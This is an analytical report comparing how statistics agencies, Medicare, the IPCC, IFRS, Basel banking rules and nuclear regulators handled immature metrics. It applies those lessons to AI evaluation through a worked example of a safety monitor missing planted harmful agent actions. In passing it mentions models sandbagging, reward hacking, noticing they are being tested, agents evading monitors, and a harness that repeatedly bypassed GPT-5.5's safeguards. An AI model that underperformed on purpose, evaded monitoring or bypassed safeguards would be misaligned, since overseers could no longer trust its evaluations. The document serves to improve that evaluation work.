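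The review was quick, and OSR mainly consulted expert users such as the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Scottish and Welsh governments. If these users found the permitted uses unclear, ordinary readers probably did too. Some users also told OSR that they had not known about the survey's problems before ONS withheld the estimates, although others had been raising concerns for months.

At least some people noticed the "experimental" label. A news report, *UK statistics office to publish adjusted version of jobless rate* (2023), explained that it meant the figures were still under development and less certain. The Institute for Employment Studies, a research organisation, cancelled its usual briefing, though more because of missing detail than because of the label. Its *October Labour Market Statistics* (2023) explained that ONS had published only three headline figures, with no underlying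 data on different groups.

Warnings also tend to appear below the number. FE News' *ONS Labour Market November 2026* (2026) reported in its headline that unemployment had fallen to 4.6%, but included only in the text ONS's caution that the quarterly changes partly reflected households leaving and joining the survey. None of this evidence shows how often people ignore a label when they make a decision, but it does suggest that a label should come with a plain statement of what the figure can't support.

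The label also lost some of its meaning through long use. In 2025, ONS still described the LFS figures as in development "until further review", with no end date, although OSR's guidance calls for a timetable. ONS had a recovery programme and published updates on it, but after two years a reader could reasonably have taken "in development" to mean that the figures were not very good.

### Experimental figures and health-care measures in the United States

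The US Census Bureau uses a similar label, "experimental data products", for work with new sources or methods that may not meet all its quality standards. Like ONS, it has also used the label for an established series in an emergency. After the pandemic disrupted its large annual household survey, the American Community Survey, the Bureau decided that the standard one-year figures for 2020 were not good enough to publish. In November 2021 it instead released a smaller set of experimental estimates with different weighting, and advised against comparing them with earlier years.

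American health-care programmes go further by controlling what a new measure can affect. Medicare Advantage is the part of the public Medicare programme in which private insurers run the health plans. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, rates insurers' contracts from one to five stars, and high ratings bring bonus payments. Under a rule finalised in April 2018, CMS first proposes a new measure and takes public comments. Each insurer's results then appear on a public display page for at least two years before they count towards its rating. If CMS finds problems with reliability or validity, the measure stays on the display page for longer. A new measure receives the lowest weight in its first year in the ratings.

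Under the 2018 rule, a substantially changed measure also goes to the display page for at least two years, and CMS may keep using the old version in the ratings meanwhile. Small changes, such as updated medical codes, do not require another display period. CMS used this procedure for a measure of how many patients return to hospital soon after leaving. After the criteria for counting hospital stays were changed, the measure was on the display page for the 2022 and 2023 ratings and returned to the ratings for 2024 at the lowest weight. This prevented the new definition from suddenly changing insurers' payments, but the example doesn't show whether the wait exposed any faults.

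CMS has taken almost the opposite approach with clinicians. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System raises or lowers what Medicare pays them according to their performance. In late 2018, CMS adopted a rule against publishing results from a new measure during its first two years of use, although the measure can affect clinicians' pay during that time. After the two years, CMS decides whether the measure is suitable for the public. Clinicians receive confidential feedback on their performance and get 30 days to preview their results before CMS publishes them.

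| Procedure | Who decides | What happens during the trial | Length | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK statistics in development | The producer | Public figures with a label and a plan | Months to several years | The producer publishes them as official statistics or stops |
| Medicare Advantage display page | CMS, after public comment | Public results that do not affect ratings | At least two years | The measure enters the ratings at low weight |
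| New clinician measures | CMS | Private results that may affect pay | First two years of use | CMS judges the measure suitable for the public |

The display page seems the better model for a measure whose errors could cost someone money, because outsiders can examine the results before anything depends on them. Confidential feedback is better when the main danger is that the public will misread a result. It also lets the people being measured point out mistakes in their own data. But they have reason to look for mistakes only in results that make them look bad, so their corrections could bias the figures in their favour.

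### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could easily adopt several of these practices. It could write down a trial's criteria and expected end before the trial starts, state which uses a figure cannot support, and return a metric to an earlier stage when its definition changes. It could also publish an indicator of the metric's reliability beside the metric, as ONS does with response rates. For tests of AI agents, one candidate is the share of tasks in which the model appears to know that it is being tested, which OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. A rising share would be a warning that the main result was becoming less trustworthy, even if that result had not changed.

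The waiting periods are much harder to copy. CMS can compare hundreds of insurance contracts on the same measure every year to see whether the results are stable and separate good plans from bad ones. The LFS interviews tens of thousands of households every quarter. An AI evaluator has only a handful of leading developers to compare, and each new model may behave differently from the last. After two years on a display page, a metric would mostly describe models no longer in use. It would probably make more sense to run a trial for a set number of model releases than for a set number of years.

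The larger difference is that an AI developer often writes the test, runs it on its own model and chooses whether to publish the result. Insurers supply much of the data behind their star ratings, but they do not write the measures or decide when a trial is over. ONS decides when trials of its own statistics are over, but the employment rate does not measure ONS's performance. Applying the British rule to AI would let a company decide when a metric used to evaluate its own models is ready.

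Even ONS had trouble judging its own work. Users told OSR that ONS's communications played down how serious the survey's problems were. A parliamentary committee later concluded that organisational culture was a significant factor in the problems at ONS, and the UK Statistics Authority, ONS's parent body, has accepted that finding (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full*, 2026). ONS had no product to sell, and a regulator was watching it. A developer with a model to release has a stronger motive to end a trial early if the figure is flattering and to prolong it if not. Someone outside the company should therefore have a say in when the trial ends.

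## How climate science, finance and nuclear safety moved from descriptions to numbers

Before a publisher can release a number on a trial basis, someone has to decide that a number is justified. Climate scientists base that decision on the strength of the evidence. International standards for company climate reports largely leave it to the company, while the European Union set dates for introducing numbers. American nuclear regulators, after a bad start, eventually asked whether the analysis behind a number was good enough for its intended use. Banking regulators also followed a timetable, but supervisors saw the numbers before the public did.

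### Climate science: as precise as the evidence allows

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its reports cover some quantities that scientists can measure closely and others that they barely understand. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave the panel's three working groups a common way to decide how precise to be.

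The guidance separates confidence from likelihood. Confidence is a judgement about whether a finding is valid, expressed in words from "very low" to "very high". It depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability, which authors can also express in set phrases. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. Authors can therefore have high confidence that something is unlikely, and the guidance warns against reading a confidence level as a probability.

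Authors then choose from six levels of precision. The right-hand column gives an invented example about how much a melting ice sheet will add to sea level by 2100.

| What scientists know | What the authors state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The processes are poorly known or nobody can measure them | The state of the evidence and agreement, with no confidence level | Warm water may destabilise the ice (limited evidence, low agreement) |
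| The direction of the effect | Confidence in the direction, where possible | The ice sheet will raise sea level (high confidence) |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence in that magnitude, where possible | The rise will be tens of centimetres (medium confidence) |
| A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | 10 to 40 cm (medium confidence) |
| A probability | The likelihood of the outcome | A rise of 10 to 40 cm is likely |
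| A full probability distribution | Percentiles or a graph, including the extremes | A 5% chance of less than 8 cm, and a 5% chance of more than 60 cm |

Authors should pick the level that "conveys the most information to the reader", given what they know. This prevents them from using vague language when they could give a range, or giving a probability based on weak evidence, since the last two levels require high or very high confidence. At every level, the guidance requires a "traceable account" of how the evidence led to the finding.

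By these rules, the 7% miss rate belongs on different levels depending on the claim. For the kind of action it planted, the team can give a range and a probability, because it has 200 attempts and knows how it made them. For a real agent trying to escape notice, the team may only be able to say that the monitor would probably miss more. Anyone who applies the 7% figure to such an agent has skipped several levels.

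The guidance also warns that experts can be overconfident. Groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it, so the guidance suggests that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Experts also underestimate structural uncertainty, the possibility that their whole picture of a process is incomplete or wrong. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" when they don't know, because the phrase means a probability between 33% and 66%.

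In 2007, the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report projected that sea level would rise 26 to 59 cm by the 2090s in its highest-emission scenario. That range left out rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not understand well enough to project. The report said so and gave no upper bound. But 59 cm was the largest number in the table, and a hurried reader could easily have taken it for the worst case.

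The Fifth Assessment Report in 2013 included rapid ice flow and gave a likely range of 52 to 98 cm of sea level rise by 2100 for its highest scenario. It separately covered a possible collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor, but could not give that a probability. It stated with medium confidence that a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century. The Sixth Assessment Report in 2021 kept the 2010 approach to uncertainty and gave a likely range of 63 to 101 cm under very high emissions. It also stated, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out.

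The panel moved from description to numbers in stages, putting numbers on the processes it understood and describing the rest. In 2021, the outcomes it only described included one about twice as bad as the top of the likely range. Mastrandrea and colleagues had allowed for this by asking authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern and to report on the extremes. The 2007 table shows the danger of publishing only the part that is ready, even with an honest note beside it.

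The approach relies on authors being willing to admit how little they know. The guidance allows different confidence levels for the same evidence and agreement, so two careful teams could rate the same finding differently. That is tolerable for the IPCC because its authors aren't assessing their own products and have little to gain from reporting a narrow range.

### Company climate reports: when a figure would be useless

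A company has something to gain from how it reports its own climate risks. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which writes reporting standards for investors, had to decide when a company could leave out an uncertain number. Its *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023) requires a company to describe, in words and figures, how climate change affects its finances now and is likely to affect them later. The figures can be single amounts or ranges. IFRS S1, the companion standard for sustainability in general, has the same rule.

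A company may omit figures for the financial effects of a climate risk if it cannot separate those effects from others, or if measurement uncertainty is so high that the figures "would not be useful". For future effects only, it may also omit the figures if it lacks the skills, capabilities or resources to produce them. It still has to report its greenhouse gas emissions in tonnes.

A company that leaves out a figure must explain why. It must also describe the effect in words and name the lines in its accounts that the risk has affected or is likely to affect, such as revenue or the value of its buildings. Finally, it must give a figure for the combined effect of the climate risk and the other factors it can't be separated from, unless that figure would not be useful either. The IFRS Foundation's *Disclosing information about anticipated financial effects applying ISSB Standards* (2025) gives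 the example of a company whose sales are falling, partly because of a weak economy and partly because customers want greener products. The company can report the total fall even though it can't tell how much is due to each cause.

This idea is useful for any immature metric, because a publisher that can't support the number it was asked for can often support a coarser one. The Foundation gives another similar example, in which a mining company faces a possible carbon tax. The company reports that it expects to spend up to 100 million currency units on cleaner equipment, including 10 to 12 million in the first two years. Those figures come from its own plans, so it can give them without predicting the full cost of the tax.

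The standards also limit the reasons a company can give for not reporting. It cannot cite a lack of skills if it can afford to acquire them. It cannot claim that information is too costly to obtain if it already uses that information to set its strategy or manage its risks. It can withhold commercially sensitive information about an opportunity, such as a planned sale of a subsidiary, but not about a risk. Under similar rules, an AI developer that used a miss rate to approve a release would find it hard to claim that the figure was unavailable.

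The main weakness is that the company decides whether its figures would be useful. The IFRS Foundation explains that "useful" means relevant and faithful to what the information is meant to represent, which is close to validity, but the standards set no numerical limit on uncertainty. The first two exemptions never expire, even for a rich and experienced company, which is reasonable because some effects may remain inseparable however much a company spends. But a company that would rather not publish an embarrassing estimate can make the same argument, and an outsider without the underlying data will struggle to refute it.

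The Foundation expects disclosures to improve as companies build their skills, but the exemptions set no deadline for this. Companies evidently still find the task hard. *Managing uncertainty in sustainability disclosure* (2025), a study by the international business council WBCSD, identifies the use of estimates and assumptions about financial effects as one of two main challenges. The study drew on the council's members and other stakeholders, who know the practical problems well but also stand to benefit from flexible rules.

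There is better evidence about what happens once a government requires a number. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) describes how companies' climate reporting went from inconsistent voluntary statements to a common framework in 2017 and then to mandatory standards. It cites research on Britain, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8%, compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe, after the government required them to publish the figures annually. But emissions are much easier to measure than future financial losses, so the finding supports requiring a figure once a workable method exists but is little help in deciding whether one does.

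### Europe's timetable

The European Union asked for similar information but set a deadline for figures. Under the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, adopted in 2023, a company could omit the expected financial effects of climate change from its first report. For its first three years, it could describe them in words alone if producing figures was impracticable, but after that it would have to give figures. The large listed companies that began reporting for the 2024 financial year would therefore have had to give figures in their reports for 2027.

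A timetable like this means the regulator doesn't have to judge thousands of individual excuses. It also gives companies a reason to start collecting data early, since they know when it will be due. But the dates are based on a guess about how fast methods will improve, and the people who set the dates can change them.

The EU began scaling back its sustainability reporting rules in 2025. In April it postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. In July the European Commission let companies that had started continue to omit expected financial effects from their reports for 2025 and 2026, so they did not yet have to describe those effects even in words. In December, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to limit the reporting requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million. The EU's technical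 adviser on the standards also proposed a much shorter list of required information.

The main argument for these changes was that reporting cost European companies too much. That may be right, but whether the figures had become reliable is a separate question. Most companies had never had to produce them, so nobody could yet have known how useful they would be. Companies can't put off a figure indefinitely when the deadline is fixed by law, but a legislature can still delay it indefinitely by changing the deadline.

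### The bank leverage ratio: from supervisors to the public

Banking regulators had more success with dates, partly because they collected data in the meantime. Before the financial crisis of 2008, many banks had borrowed heavily while their official capital ratios looked strong. Those ratios give a low weight to assets that seem safe, so a bank can hold many of them with little capital. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which agrees standards for national regulators to adopt, wanted a cruder check that did not adjust for risk. Its *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014) defines this leverage ratio as a bank's Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' money that can absorb losses, divided by its total exposures. A bank with €30 billion of capital and €1,000 billion of exposures has a leverage ratio of 3%, the proposed minimum.

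| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| January 2011 | Supervisors begin to monitor the ratio and develop templates for its components |
| January 2013 | Banks report the ratio to national supervisors, alongside the existing capital ratios |
| January 2015 | Banks publish the ratio in a common format |
| January 2018 | The 3% minimum becomes a requirement in the Basel standard |
| January 2023 | A revised definition and an additional requirement for the largest banks take effect |

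The ratio was a simple calculation from the start, so it never went through a stage of description alone. The uncertainty was about what to include and where to set the minimum. In June 2013 the Basel Committee proposed a strict definition of exposures. Banks objected strongly, and some feared they would have to raise billions in extra capital, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary. The Basel Committee (2014) relaxed the definition in several ways that January, after considering comments and analysing banks' data.

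One change concerned credit that a bank has promised but customers have not yet drawn. The proposal counted all of it as an exposure. The final version counts only part of some commitments, down to 10% for those the bank can cancel at any time without notice. Suppose a bank has €30 billion of capital, €950 billion of ordinary exposures and €100 billion of these cancellable commitments. Under the proposal, its ratio is 30 divided by 1,050, or 2.9%, and it fails. Under the final definition, the same bank's ratio is 30 divided by 960, or 3.1%, and it passes.

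The Committee presented these as technical modifications, and some of them did fix real faults, such as counting the same exposure twice when trades went through a clearing house. They also gave the banks much of what they wanted, and outsiders can't easily tell how much was concession rather than correction. But the timing helped, because the Committee made the changes a year before banks began publishing ratios in the new format. If banks had already been publishing under the stricter definition, the switch would have looked like a sudden improvement in their finances.

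The minimum stayed at 3%. The Committee had said it would test whether that level suited different kinds of bank over a full credit cycle, the long swing between easy and tight lending. The trial ended in January 2017 and probably did not cover a full cycle. Banks also knew the likely minimum throughout, so many could raise capital or cut exposures to meet it, which would have made 3% look more achievable than it had been at the start.

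The published figures came with several safeguards. Banks had to use the same template everywhere, without adding, deleting or redefining rows. They had to explain any material difference between the exposures in the ratio and the assets in their ordinary accounts, so readers could check one against the other. They also had to explain the cause of any material change since the last period and keep their old disclosures online.

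Even so, the standard let banks report ratios that were higher than usual. The 2013 proposal had used an average of three month-end ratios, according to a Basel Committee consultation paper, but the 2014 standard required the ratio on the last day of the quarter. A bank could therefore cut its short-term lending for a few days, report a high ratio and then resume lending. If the bank above had exposures of €1,050 billion for most of the quarter and €1,000 billion on the last day, it would publish a ratio of 3.0% when its usual ratio was 2.9%.

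The Basel Committee's *Statement on leverage ratio window-dressing behaviour* (2018) noted unusual swings in some financial markets around the ends of quarters. It called window-dressing unacceptable because it defeated the purpose of the leverage ratio requirement. In 2019, the Committee had banks disclose both quarter-end and daily average values for the type of lending that was easiest to adjust. A large gap between the two would show readers that the quarter-end figure was unrepresentative.

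The Committee issued that warning only after the ratio had been published for more than three years, although it had studied the ratio since 2011. If people have little to gain from a good figure during a trial, the trial may not show how they will behave once they do. Similarly, a developer that knows when an evaluator will test its monitor could run a stricter version that week.

The later stages were delayed. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017) scheduled the revised definition for January 2022, and the Basel Committee (2020) postponed it by a year so that banks and supervisors could deal with Covid-19. National law added to the delay. The European Union, for example, did not make the 3% minimum legally binding until June 2021, and a Basel Committee progress report noted that many jurisdictions had missed agreed dates for some Basel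 standards. But the early stages, in which banks reported their figures to supervisors and then published them, gave regulators a working measure while they were still debating the rest.

### Reactor safety: how a regulator disowned a number

Nuclear regulators published a detailed risk estimate early and later had to back away from it. In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) released the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a severe accident at a commercial nuclear power plant. Because such accidents were too rare to count, the team, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from possible failures, such as a burst pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system then worked or failed. They multiplied the probabilities along each path, then added the results for the paths that ended in a melted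 core. The total was about one chance in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Most people encountered the study through its executive summary, which was short and reassuring. According to one graph, 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill a large number of people. The summary gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the NRC. The group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the stated uncertainties were "greatly understated". The study's team had lacked data on many components, had trouble predicting how operators would behave, and handled linked failures poorly. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps will fail once in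 a million attempts. If a single cause, such as a flood, always disables both, they will fail together once in 1,000. When the team lacked evidence about the link, it sometimes used the midpoint between two such figures on a logarithmic scale, which in this example is about one in 32,000. The reviewers considered that choice arbitrary, and a narrow margin of error around the resulting number would be arbitrary too.

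The group nevertheless thought the method was an advance and urged the NRC to use it more widely. It criticized the executive summary most harshly, because it considered the summary a poor description of the report and easy to misuse in public debate. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping, but the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to risk while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. It had been quite informative about the sources of danger, even though its headline figure of one in 20,000 was unreliable. A single accident couldn't show whether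 that figure was correct.

This distinction applies to many immature metrics. A team can learn which failures are most common in its test well before it can say how often failures will happen in the world. With the monitor, the finding that slow actions spread over many steps get through more often may be more reliable than the 7%, because crude test actions could distort the overall rate without changing the order of the weaknesses. But a missing type of attack would distort both.

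Over the following decades, plant operators carried out their own probabilistic risk assessments, as these studies came to be called, and the NRC began to rely on them for more decisions. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using them as far as the methods and data allowed. Guidance from 1998 let operators use them to support changes at a plant, such as testing a pump less often. The guidance focused largely on how much a change would increase risk, and kept other protections, such as multiple barriers against a release, as separate requirements.

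But the assessments varied in quality, and NRC staff had to judge each one separately. In December 2003 the commissioners told them to move to common standards in phases. At first, reviewers would continue case by case. In the next phase, the parts of an assessment that mattered to the decision at hand would have to meet published standards. Later, a plant would need an assessment good enough for all the uses the NRC then foresaw, and the most advanced methods could follow after that. The NRC issued a trial version of its guide to judging technical quality in 2004 and a revised version in 2007.

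Professional engineering societies wrote the detailed standards, and reviewers from outside the plant's team checked the assessments against them. An operator who wanted to use a number to relax a requirement therefore had to show that the number was good enough for that purpose. An operator with a weaker assessment could keep following the ordinary rules. This gave operators a reason to improve their assessments without forcing anyone to rely on a bad one.

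### Four triggers compared

| What triggers the move to a number | Who decides | What happens if the number isn't ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence (IPCC) | Expert authors | They use a less precise statement | Depends on candid, disinterested judges |
| A company's own judgement (IFRS S1 and S2) | The reporting company | It explains the omission and gives a description or a combined figure | The company may prefer not to know or tell |
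| A calendar (European standards, Basel) | Legislators or regulators | The number arrives anyway, or someone moves the date | The date has no direct link to quality |
| A quality standard (US nuclear regulation) | The regulator, with outside reviewers | The number cannot support the decision | Requires agreed methods and skilled reviewers |

The IPCC's approach is the best guide to how precisely to state a finding. It is also the easiest to adopt, because a developer could use it in a system card now, without any new institution. As a rule for companies, it would fail where the IFRS exemption is weakest, because each company would decide whether the evidence for its own metric was good enough.

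The nuclear approach deals with that problem by letting people rely on a number only if it is good enough. It works best when the company wants something in return, such as permission to relax a safeguard. A company has much less reason to develop a number that could only bring it trouble. The approach also developed slowly, with almost 25 years between the NRC's retreat in 1979 and its plan for phased standards, even though the industry operated similar reactors throughout. AI developers have no agreed methods and do not have decades to write them.

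A calendar is the only one of the four that can force a reluctant company to act by a particular time. But the European and Basel examples suggest that having figures to examine before the deadline matters more than the deadline itself. Basel's supervisors received banks' data for two years before publication, so they had grounds for changing the definition. Europe postponed its requirement when most companies had produced no figures.

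A regulator could also combine the triggers. It could set a deadline for a developer either to publish a number that meets a quality standard or to publish a coarser figure or a description and explain publicly why it can't meet the standard. The developer would then have to decide by the deadline but wouldn't have to publish a bad number. AI law would still need to assign someone other than the developer to judge the explanation, and to limit how often the developer could use this option. For the 7% miss rate, the developer might meet the first deadline with only a range, a list of the actions the monitor misses most often and a statement that nobody has yet tested the monitor against an agent trying to hide.

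## Testing whether a metric is ready for the next stage

A quality standard like the nuclear regulators' only works if a number can fail it. An AI metric should pass six checks. The first is whether the test gives the same result when repeated. If it doesn't, the later checks will mostly measure noise.

All six use the same invented example. The developer with the monitor has written 150 new scenarios for each of two models, A and B, and instructs the model to do something harmful in every one. The monitor misses 18 of A's harmful actions (12%) and 12 of B's (8%). The developer wants to announce that A is harder to monitor.

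### Variation between runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may do the same task differently the second time. To see how much this matters, the team repeats the whole test without changing anything and calculates the standard deviation of the results:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (r − 1) )

Here xᵢ is the result of run i, x̄ is the average result and r is the number of runs. If the monitor misses 18, 15, 20, 17 and 20 of model A's actions in five runs, the average is 18 and the squared deviations add up to 18. The standard deviation is √(18/4), or about 2.1 misses, which is 1.4 percentage points.

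The check fails if repeated runs of one model differ by about as much as the gap the team wants to report. Model A's runs range from 10.0% to 13.3%, a spread nearly as large as the 4-point gap between the models, so one run of each is not enough. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing evaluations, warns that scores for one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

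Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but five runs of 150 scenarios are not 750 independent cases. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, and always failed on another third. Rerunning those tasks adds very little information. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model five attempts at each of 15 tasks and calculated the uncertainty by task. Treating every attempt as independent would typically have made the intervals about two-thirds as wide.

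### Sampling error

The 150 scenarios are also only a sample of those the team could have written. The standard error of the difference between two rates is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) = √( 0.12 × 0.88/150 + 0.08 × 0.92/150 ) ≈ 0.0346

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is 4 ± 6.8, or about −2.8 to 10.8 points. Model A could be almost 11 points harder to monitor than model B, or nearly 3 points easier. The metric fails this test because the interval includes zero, so the team can't rank the models.

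The team can also calculate how many scenarios it would need for each model:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880

The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real 4-point difference. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a framework for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to justify their sample size and give the smallest effect they could detect. With 150 scenarios per model, the team could reliably detect only a much larger gap, such as 8% versus 19%.

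An easier improvement is to give both models the same scenarios. If the monitor misses 8 scenarios for both models, 10 for A alone and 4 for B alone, the totals are still 18 and 12. The results differ on only 14 scenarios, so the interval shrinks to about −0.8 to 8.8 points, but it still includes zero, so the models can't be ranked.

Similar scenarios have the opposite effect. Suppose the 150 scenarios consist of 30 situations, each worded in five ways. A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the variance triples, so the 150 scenarios give as much information as 50 independent ones, and the original interval widens to about −7.7 to 15.7 points. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) avoids this problem by averaging the results for all versions of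 each scenario before comparing systems.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) gives guidance on more detailed methods. It uses models that estimate each item's difficulty and how much of the variation in results comes from each source. For the monitor, these models could show whether a few very hard scenarios account for most of the misses.

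### Grader error

The team also needs to know how often the grader is wrong. In the example, the grader is a third model that reads each log and decides whether the monitor missed a harmful action. To check it, people label a sample of cases without seeing its verdicts. They find that it flags 90% of true misses and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The observed rate is therefore:

observed = 0.90 × true + 0.05 × (1 − true)

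Solving for the true rate gives:

- Model A: (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.85 ≈ 8.2%
- Model B: (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

Both rates fall because real misses are rare. The monitor catches most of the 150 actions, and the grader wrongly marks 5% of those as misses. These errors probably account for about 7 of model A's 18 apparent misses.

Dividing by 0.85 increases the gap between the models from 4 points to 4.7, but it also widens the interval, to about −3.3 to 12.7 points, so the evidence for a gap is no stronger. This interval is still calculated as if the grader's error rates were known exactly. If the false-flag rate was estimated from 100 correctly caught actions, of which the grader flagged 5, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. If it is above 8%, the formula gives model B a negative miss rate, which is impossible.

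The check fails if plausible changes in the grader's error rates would change the conclusion. For example, the grader might make more errors on one model's logs because they are harder to read. If it wrongly flagged 8% of A's caught actions and 4% of B's, both true miss rates would be just under 5%, and the gap would almost disappear. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers software for small samples scored by model graders. But with only 30 flags to check, the simplest remedy is for people to read them all.

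### Sensitivity to harness and budget

Next, the team changes one setting at a time and measures how much the result changes. For example, the team might let the monitor read more of each log or give the agents more computing time. The metric fails this check if a reasonable alternative setting changes the result by more than the difference the team wants to report.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in UK AISI's tests of hacking on simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as performance under the harness and budget used, and as a lower bound on what the model can do.

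METR (2026) found much less sensitivity when it compared its own simple harnesses with two commercial coding tools. It used the bootstrap, redrawing the results at random many times to see how much its estimates varied. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7% of the redraws, and GPT-5 did better in OpenAI's Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling the budget for Claude Code barely changed the preliminary estimate. But METR's measurements are noisy enough that this comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

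The best harness also depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI recommends shared conditions for comparing models, and the strongest credible set-up for testing what one model can do. For a safeguard, it recommends the strongest attack that a relevant adversary could mount. For example, UK AISI's testers used Codex to build a harness that kept reusing a successful method of bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards. A test of the monitor that gives agents no chance to retry or adapt would support only a claim about unsophisticated attackers.

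### Room at the top of the scale

Errors in a test can cap scores below 100%. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be noise.

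The team should count the cases that the best model still fails and check whether those cases are sound. The best possible miss rate is zero. If the monitor misses none of n actions, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, so a perfect score on 150 actions is compatible with missing one in 50. A metric fails this check if the best result is within measurement error of the best possible score, because the test could then reveal a decline but not an improvement.

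### Agreement with independent evidence

A test could pass all these checks and still measure the wrong thing. To look for this problem, the team needs evidence that doesn't share the test's weaknesses, such as real incidents or examples of harmful actions written by people outside the team.

In the example, an outside evaluator writes 40 actions for model A without seeing the developer's own. The monitor misses 14 of them, or 35%, which is 23 points above the developer's figure. The 95% interval for that difference is about 7 to 39 points. The metric fails this check because the monitor is clearly worse at catching actions the developer didn't write. Forty cases were enough to show this because the difference was large.

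In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for combining metrics with different weaknesses. They warn that benchmarks may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research, and suggest also tracking how researchers spend their time and how often people miss errors made by AI.

Evaluators should also read transcripts of what the model did. OpenAI lists five things that can distort a score: reward hacking, refusals, answers that appeared in training data, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deliberate underperformance by telling it, in effect, that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, which was reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the control condition.

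### What the checks reveal about METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a widely cited measure of AI progress, and METR has published enough about it for outsiders to apply most of these checks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than humans do.

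METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6 (a value chosen for illustration), the model has about an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 34% chance on a 36-hour task. The same curve gives an 80% time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), or about 1.2 hours.

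METR calculates its intervals by resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that METR's David Rein said the estimate is very noisy. His colleague Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed an earlier estimate of about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20 hours.

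The interval is so wide at the top because METR has few tasks that Opus 4.6 can't do. METR (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more among the 228 in its current suite, and had measured human times for only 5 of them. None takes longer than 30 hours, so the curve beyond that point is extrapolated. New tasks are also expensive. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find an experienced programmer willing to spend weeks on it.

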